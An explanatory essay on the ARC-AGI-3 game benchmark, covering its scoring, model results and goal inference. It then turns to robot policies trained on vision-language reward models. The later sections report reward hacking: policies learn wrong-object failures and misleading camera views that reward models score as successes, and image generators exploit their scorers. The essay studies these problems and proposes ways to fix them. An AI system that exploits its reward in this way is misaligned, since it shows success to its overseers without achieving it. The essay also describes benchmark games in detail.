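ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, avoids the problems of fame and timing because its games are new and nothing changes until the player acts. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 public and 110 hidden. Each frame is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go".

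A model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It can also see which level it is on, so it can detect when it has completed one. The first level is easy and introduces the game's main mechanics, and later levels add to them.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. So although it is often said that people can solve all the games, a typical person may not be able to.

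### The clues in one game

In LS20, one of the public games, the opening frame suggests the goal before anyone reaches it. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, lists what the frame contains:

- a blue and orange square on a tiled floor
- a white and grey plus sign, six steps away
- a black box with a small blue shape inside
- a larger blue shape in the lower left corner
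- a yellow bar and three small red squares near the edge.

Pressing an arrow key moves the blue and orange square by one tile and shortens the bar, so the square is the player and the bar shows how many moves remain. The large blue shape is the same as the one in the box, but twice the size and turned by 90 degrees. This resemblance is the main clue to the goal. Stepping on the plus turns the large shape so that the two match, and walking into the box then ends the level.

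*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) calls the large shape a key. The player can enter the box only if the key has the right shape, colour and orientation, and later levels have floor tiles that change the key's colour and shape. With six shapes, four colours and four orientations, there are 96 possible keys.

Other goals fit the opening frame. The player might only need to make the shapes match, or might have to collect the plus. Completing the level shows that a series of moves was enough, but not which moves were necessary.

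Many games are harder to interpret than LS20. Banwait wrote a program that uses fixed rules about how games usually look to guess each object's role, such as player or goal, from a single frame. On 23 games not used to develop the program, its guesses were right only 6% to 50% of the time. A VLM might guess better, but some roles become clear only when the player acts.

### How the score works

The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing the game for the first time. As Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, write the rule, a completed level earns

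S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the median number among the people who completed the level (the higher of the two middle values if their number is even). An unfinished level earns 0.

On level 1 of LS20, for example, six people whose recordings Aioanei and colleagues analysed needed 13, 15, 15, 17, 23 and 39 actions. If these six set the baseline, h is 17. A model that needs 21 actions then scores (17/21)², or 66%, and one that needs 46 scores 14%. A model that needs 13 would score 171% by the formula, but the cap reduces this to 115%.

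A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. The score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. LS20 has seven levels with a total weight of 28, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first four and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/28, or 36%. The final score is the average over all games.

Players probably work out much of the goal on level 1, which is worth only 1/28 of the score in LS20. An agent can therefore explore wastefully there and lose few points, and its result depends mostly on whether it can reach the goal as the levels get harder. Some later levels still test goal inference to some extent because they change what the player must do, as when the key's colour starts to matter.

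### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark appeared, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By November 2026, several models were close to the maximum on one of the two setups that ARC Prize uses:

| Model, month in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
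| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the figures come from ARC Prize's pages. Its *Results* page gives one score per model, apparently the higher of the standard and Provider Adapter scores, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably its Provider Adapter score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives the model's standard score, 79%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) also quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

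The setups differ in what a model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

The adapter followed a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC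 Prize now publishes results for both setups.

The adapter's results show more clearly whether a model can find a goal. On the standard setup, a model that works out the goal of LS20 and then loses its reasoning has to work it out again, so a low score may reflect forgetting. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort.

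At maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which it could hardly have done without finding most of the goals. Leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics, which suggests that understanding the game is the harder part for them. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even in games they could solve.

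These results are strong, but the player works under easier conditions than a reward model that watches recordings. The player can try things out, and moving to the next level confirms each success. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike a task such as tidying a room.

### Number grids and images

ARC Prize's own setup sends each frame as text, with rows of numbers that stand for colours. Scores from this setup are therefore evidence of how well models infer goals from symbols, and provide very little evidence about vision.

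*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models aren't limited by their ability to read the frames. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the official setup and 97.1% with a setup from Duke University, although the game sent frames in the same format both times. But the Duke setup let the model analyse earlier frames with Python code, which could also make up for misreading the numbers in them. On another game, the model scored 0% with both setups.

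Banwait takes the opposite view, that performance is limited by perception rather than planning. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of LS20 under four conditions. Given the number grid, it used 200 to 300 actions, kept running into walls and never finished. Given an image, it needed 12 to 24 actions. It needed 12 with a written description of the scene's structure, and 6 when it could also write search programs. This is the reverse of the ConceptARC result, where OpenAI's o3 did far better with numbers than with images. However, Banwait ran each condition only once, on one level.

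On a harder level of LS20, the same model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots, but finished in 6 actions when it also had a text explaining what each object was for and how the mechanics worked. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had misperceived the scene. The result shows that the model could reach the goal once it understood the level. But the text also revealed most of the goal, so the model may have failed without it because it couldn't infer the goal, rather than because it misperceived the scene.

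The disagreement depends partly on what "perception" means. Banwait counts any wrong belief about what an object is or does as a perception error, and says such errors account for 72% of the score lost on games where the agent got stuck. By this definition, a player who sees the plus sign perfectly but thinks it is something to collect has made a perception error, even though a better image would not correct it.

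An open model averaged 59.4% across all 25 public games without Banwait's computed descriptions and 63.5% with them, a much smaller difference than in the LS20 tests. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Keeping the images and looking again

Han and colleagues provide better evidence about images. Their VISTA setup, from October 2026, shows the model a picture of the current frame and stores every earlier frame. The model can reopen any stored frame and enlarge part of it. They added the components one at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

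| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official setup with number grids | 13.3 |
| Images instead of grids | 47.3 |
| More actions and time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.8 |
| Notes that the model keeps | 70.1 |
| Stored frames it can reopen and enlarge | 94.1 |
| Exact pixel colours on request | 99.0 |

The jump from 13.3 to 47.3 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of vision, because the first figure comes from the official run, while Han and colleagues accessed the model through different software for the others.

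Han and colleagues also replaced the images with number grids in the finished VISTA setup. Once the model had a good memory, it did about equally well with either format, though with grids it used slightly more actions and more than twice as much text and image data per game (71.9 million tokens instead of 30.7 million). A grid takes up about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308, so they suspect that images help partly by leaving the model more room to reason.

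Letting the model look again at stored frames mattered more, raising the score from 70.1 to 94.1. In one recorded play, the model compared four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct a map. In another, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple mark. A robot judge that could reopen frames might catch some of the errors that models make when they see each image only once.

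With VISTA, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 and used 7,302 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed every game but had the most difficulty with LS20, where it took 1,135 actions. The baseline for that game was 776, and Opus 5 took 458.

These games don't require a model to see much detail. GPT-5.6 Sol did just as well with images half as wide and half as high. When Han and colleagues drew the same games in 3D, its score fell to 84.1 and its actions more than doubled, to 20,640. On 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines from *BabyVision*, it scored 63.2% with VISTA's tools, compared with 92.3% for people. A model can find the goal of nearly every public game and still miss fine detail in other pictures.

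Both models came out after the public games, so their training data may have included those games. Han and colleagues didn't test VISTA on hidden games. The leaderboard scores come from a hidden set, so prior exposure is a less likely explanation for them.

### Winning without the right rule

A model can complete a level with a mistaken idea of the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded plays, using AI tools whose findings the foundation's staff checked by hand. In a game called KA59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed level 1 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The real mechanic involved pushing and matching shapes. Level 2 required this, and the model never recovered.

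In CD82, one model discovered within six moves how to turn a container and pour paint, but it never worked out that it should use these actions to copy the pattern in the corner of the screen. GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for the arcade game Breakout. Both models scored below 1% on the hidden games, so their play is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but it shows errors that a score would not reveal.

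Aioanei and colleagues examined the same problem in more detail with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model they ran in compressed form. Level 1 of LS20 requires one turn of the key. In two of four plays, the model turned it more than once, five times in one and nine in the other, because it inferred that the level would end when the key matched. In a play by a later version of the system, the model inferred that it had collected the plus and then walked to the box. The box would have opened whether or not this was true, so winning couldn't reveal the mistake. The model corrected it several replies later.

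On level 3, the model detected the new colour tile in all four plays, but in three it still first took a key of the wrong colour to the box and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player went to the colour tile before the turning tile.

Aioanei and colleagues also had AI readers examine 50 plays in which the model got stuck, mostly on levels that it completed in other plays. The model stated a possible rule in all 50. According to the readers, it tested the rule properly before relying on it in 11 plays, partly in 25 and not at all in 14. These counts are uncertain, because a second reading of 32 of the plays found a test in 21, while the first had found one in 8.

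Training the model to check its rules made it play worse. It checked 82% of the rules it wrote as code against the record, up from 18%, but the number of levels it completed on 30 games outside the training data fell from 141 to 55. It may have run out of time, because each game had a time limit and the trained model's typical reply was more than three times as long. Every training example included a check, so the model could not learn when checking is worth the effort.

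In one case, the model never saw the evidence, because the setup shows it only the final board when it plays several moves in a row. In the game VC33, a bar turned orange after the fourth of seven clicks and grey again after the fifth, so the model was never shown the orange bar. When given a written note about the orange bar, the model completed the level in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 9 of 20 without the note. Similar notes at points in three other games made no difference.

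Getting stuck is also weak evidence that a model can't find the goal. When Aioanei and colleagues restarted four failed plays from an earlier point and gave the model no help, it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts. Their competition entry scored 34.38 on hidden games, under rules that allow only one processor and no internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 72.56%, so skipped tests may be less of a problem in stronger systems.

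### How people guess the goal

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played. The data cover 144 completed plays of the 25 public games by 64 people. Each remark is matched to a move, so the recordings can show when a player worked out the goal and when they reached it.

In TU93, a maze-like game, one player identified a green endpoint as the goal before move 14 and reached it on move 23. The player inferred the goal from the picture and general experience with games, since nothing in the game had confirmed it yet.

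Such early recognition is unusual. Liu and colleagues listed each game's mechanisms, including its winning conditions, and noted when each first took effect and when the player first understood it. People understood 57 of 1,425 mechanisms (4.0%) before first seeing them work. Five AI systems with specially designed setups understood between 7.3% and 11.3% this early, though they may have encountered the public games in training. These figures cover all mechanisms, not just goals, so they don't measure how often people guess a goal early.

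People were often openly unsure of the goal. Liu and colleagues counted 57 such occasions, and on 36 of them the player had at least one possible goal in mind. In 119 successful AI plays, they counted 83 such occasions, and the model named a possible goal on 79. When people acted to gain information, they explored without a specific idea about 41% of the time, compared with 11% for the AI systems. Both groups tested a specific idea about half the time.

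GPT-5.6 Sol did much of this labelling. In a manual check, 97 of 100 labels for first understanding were correct. However, a person may understand something long before mentioning it, and the data exclude everyone who failed to finish a game.

People also compared the games with ones they knew in 26% of their plays, and AI systems did so in 22% of theirs. One AI system recognised that LF52 works like peg solitaire. A person playing BP35 thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, but dropped the idea when they tried it and it didn't work. GPT-5.5's mistake with Breakout came from not dropping a bad comparison.

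After people had understood all the main mechanisms of a level, they needed another 95 actions on average to complete it, while the AI systems needed 49. The AI systems therefore use fewer actions than people partly because they reach the goal more efficiently once they know how the level works. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because Liu and colleagues asked the human participants to describe their thoughts in detail and not to hurry.

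## Whether an accurate score stays reliable when a policy is trained on it

When a policy trains on a model's scores, its behaviour shifts towards whatever scores well, including failures that the model wrongly scores as successes. A scoring error that affects only a few recordings in a test set can therefore produce one of the policy's main behaviours.

*CriticHack*, from October 2026, reports training runs that passed both of the checks developers usually rely on and still taught a robot to act on the wrong object. Before training, developers check that the reward model separates successes from failures. During training, they check that the true success rate rises. The second check would have exposed the problem with the nut task in Demo2Reward, where the policy collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

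### The middle drawer and the red cube

In the study's drawer task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, either blue or nearly the same red, is a decoy, and stacking it instead counts as a wrong-object failure.

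The policies first learned from demonstrations, and the team then trained them further on one of several rewards. The reward from Robometer, which learned mainly by comparing recordings, was its estimated probability of success at the last of eight frames. The reward from RoboReward-8B, which learned to grade attempts, was its expected grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For the drawer, the control reward came from the simulator and was the distance the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by the required 54 mm and capped at 1.

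Before this training, the drawer policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. After 5,040 training attempts, these rates had changed as follows:

| Reward used in training | Success (percentage points) | Wrong-object failure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9 points in all five Robometer runs and by at most about 4 points in the five simulator runs.

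The team then tested the policies on a real arm with a full-scale copy of the cabinet, running 120 trials for each kind of reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the simulator-trained policies in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's reward. The 14-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between the Robometer and simulator-trained policies could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points, but it agrees with the simulation results.

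Robometer's scores depend on whether the instruction is to open a drawer, but hardly on which drawer it names. When the team scored the same drawer recordings under the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, higher than the 0.60 for attempts that opened the top one.

### Why training increases both outcomes

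Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces an attempt τ, and let r(τ) be the attempt's score. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r under π − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL measures how far π has moved from π₀ and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define a reweighted version of the old behaviour:

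π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition turns the quantity to maximise into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the old policy with each attempt's probability multiplied by its exponentiated reward and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

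Now group the attempts by outcome. Let p₀(c) be the initial share of outcome c, r̄(c) its average score and r̄ the average over all attempts. If β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and the new share is approximately

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (r̄(c) − r̄)/β]

Training makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if success scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies the same condition for chatbots trained on human preferences, which come to agree too readily with their users.

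For the initial drawer policy, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The remaining failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little, must then have averaged about 0.18. To see the effect, suppose every attempt gets the average score of its group and β is 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
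| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increase as they replace other kinds of failure. In a second drawer layout, the team compared attempts with the same random seed before and after Robometer training. Over five runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

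The formula is only approximate for a real training run, because it only reweights behaviour the policy already had and can't account for new behaviour. When the team reweighted the initial attempts to match the observed gain in reward, the formula predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points. The actual rise averaged 10.2 points over eight Robometer runs, including three from a later repetition.

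Strong optimisation can do more damage because its outcome depends more on the highest scores than on the averages. In a restricted form of training, the policy stayed fixed and the program learned only which of 24 fixed noise inputs to give it. In one run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer who tracked true success would notice the drop. But across both tasks and two reward models, this form of training clearly increased wrong-object failures in only 11 of 29 settings.

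### How a good AUROC hides the error

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which would satisfy most developers. But that figure combines two kinds of failure. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

AUROC = λ × A(wrong object) + (1 − λ) × A(other)

where each A is the chance that a random success scores above a random failure of that kind. With 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures, λ is 14.1/82.8, or 0.17. Against wrong-object failures alone, Robometer's AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The value for the other failures follows:

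A(other) = (0.850 − 0.17 × 0.539) / 0.83 ≈ 0.91

The AUROC is high because 83% of the failures are easy to recognise. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Something close to this happened in the second drawer layout, where the overall AUROC across almost 21,000 attempts was 0.81 even though a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 37% of the time.

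Robometer's published training recipe doesn't avoid the error. It applies a penalty at every step, offset by the predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On recordings from the restricted training, that threshold stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, and it stopped the failures earlier on average, so they incurred less of the penalty. Across three runs, the recipe raised the success rate by 5.7 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 11.1.

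### A prediction made before training

The reweighting rule uses only the initial policy's attempts, so it can predict what training will do. The team tested this on the stacking task, where the initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, regardless of colour. Stacking the decoy therefore mostly replaced stacking the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes, rather than between those of wrong-object failures and all attempts.

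Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. With the near-red decoy in that position, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. The team predicted more wrong stacks in this arrangement but not in two others:

| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong stacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
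| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Training on the simulator's reward eliminated the wrong stacks in every arrangement, so the task itself didn't cause the increase.

These results strongly support the theory, but the predictions required some knowledge of the policy. In the third arrangement, applying the rule separately to each decoy colour would have given the wrong prediction for the near-red cube. The team predicted correctly by recognising that the policy chose one position for both colours.

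The blue cube's scores may also explain why these results seem to conflict with earlier work. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, reported that a real robot trained on its rewards learned to avoid moving the wrong object. Stacks of the blue decoy scored 0.12 to 0.17, far below those of the near-red one. Robometer may penalise a wrong object that looks clearly different, but not one that differs only slightly in colour or only in its place on a cabinet.

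Developers can use the same rule to test a new reward model with only 120 to 512 runs of the initial policy. They label the outcomes and check whether any type of failure scores above the attempts it competes with. The test was correct in all nine of the study's comparisons, although the team made two of those predictions after training. It can only catch types of failure that somebody has thought to label.

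### Putting the other objects back

In a wrong-object failure, the robot gets its score by moving something the instruction doesn't mention. To remove that score, the team changed the images and left Robometer as it was. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames, returns every unmentioned object to its starting position, and renders the frame again. If the robot wrongly pulled out the upper drawer, the new images show the arm where it was in the original images but the drawer in its starting position. Robometer then scores the new images with the usual instruction.

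Under this reward, the initial policy's wrong-object failures scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. The rule therefore predicts no increase in wrong-object failures. Training raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's reward did. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded about as often.

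Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the benefit came from moving them back. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unmentioned object moved more than 1 mm. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved more than 1 mm, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a scene that a program can reset and render. A robot that learns from camera images in a real kitchen has no saved state to restore. The repair also assumes that unmentioned objects should stay where they are, which is wrong if the robot has to move a chair to reach a cupboard. It doesn't fix mistakes that involve the right object, such as judging that a red cube rests on the block when it only seems to.

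Another remedy is to train a separate success classifier on labelled attempts. In the second drawer layout, this raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but it required simulator labels for 384 attempts.

### Why an earlier study saw no exploitation

Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget when they trained agents on CLIP rewards. They defined reward hacking as a fall in the true reward while the model's reward keeps rising. The main Robometer runs on the drawer task would not count as reward hacking under that definition either, because true success went up. Baumli and colleagues did not break down the remaining gap between the two rewards by type of failure, so they could have missed an increase in wrong-object failures.

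Their reward may also have prevented some of these failures, because an image that matches a rival goal better gets a lower score. This works only if the model can distinguish the goals. *CriticHack* tried a similar contrast by subtracting Robometer's score for opening the top drawer from its score for opening the middle one. This made the ranking much worse, and a randomly chosen success then outscored a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 19% of the time.

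The starting policies also differed. Baumli and colleagues' agents began by acting randomly, whereas the drawer policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt in seven. But experiments with general-purpose models show that a random start alone doesn't protect against exploitation.

### General-purpose models as the only reward

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, starting from random behaviour and using a model's progress scores as the only reward. The robots reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with GPT-5's scores and on five with Gemini's. On most of the other tasks, the final policy got high progress scores but rarely succeeded.

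Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 recordings by hand and sorted the failures by main cause. In 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's, the main cause was that the model reported a success that the images contradicted. For example, it might mistake a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. Policies learned to produce these misleading views. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may make these mistakes less often.

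SOLE-R1, the model that Schroeder and colleagues trained for this purpose, reached 50% on 24 tasks. Its failures usually came from a score too flat or noisy to learn from, while 9% came from false reports of success. Training it with reversed videos but without realistic failed attempts led to much more exploitation. This supports training on failures, particularly ones that aren't just altered successes.

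A reward can also give too weak a signal to improve a policy much, even when the policy doesn't exploit it. In *RynnValue* (2026), a real robot initially succeeded at putting a box in a drawer 50% of the time. Further training raised this to only 65% with Robometer and 70% with the RynnValue model. Secure and insecure grips looked much the same from the camera's position.

### Evidence from games, computers and images

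False positives had already caused problems with CLIP-style rewards in games. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that agents with such rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for easy actions, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of completing the harder steps. The researchers also built artificial reward models that each made only one kind of error, and found that rewarding failures lowered agents' final scores more than missing successes did.

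Exploitation can also mislead a developer choosing among saved versions of a policy. *Dream2Reward* (2026) ranked the versions from one simulated task by the reward they earned from Robo-Dopamine. The top fifth succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, whereas with the study's own reward model, the top fifth always succeeded. Rocamonde and colleagues also chose their humanoid policies by reward, using CLIP, which is safe only if a high reward still indicates true success.

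On computer tasks, training on an imperfect judge has brought clear gains. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, had a small general-purpose model, Qwen2-VL-7B, decide from the final screenshot whether an agent had completed its task. They then corrected each verdict v, which is 1 or 0, for the judge's known error rates:

corrected reward = (v − f) / (1 − f − m)

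where f is the share of failures that the judge accepts and m is the share of successes that it misses. If f is 0.1 and m is 0.2, an accepted attempt earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so failures average zero and successes average 1. Across three test suites, training with the correction raised success rates by 12.6 points on average, 5.1 more than training on the raw verdicts.

This correction assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any failure. Suppose it accepts 60% of the attempts in which the agent edits the wrong file. With the same f and m, those attempts still earn 0.71 on average after correction. Because the formula shifts and scales all rewards equally, it can't move an outcome from above the average to below it. By the reweighting rule, the same failures would still become more common. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists another remedy,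 which is to ask the judge several times and require a unanimous verdict. This has a similar weakness, since it removes random errors but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

Image generators exploit their rewards too. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on several rewards, including a human-preference score, an object detector and a VLM that checks whether the image matches the text. With each reward, the generator produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. On 202 pairs of images in which only one had such flaws, these three rewards scored the unflawed image higher in 53%, 58% and 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. Combining the preference score with the detector only partly solved the problem. A VLM with a prompt optimised on about 200 images to spot these flaws was right in 80% of pairs.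 Adding its score to the other rewards made the generated images more realistic in every combination tested.
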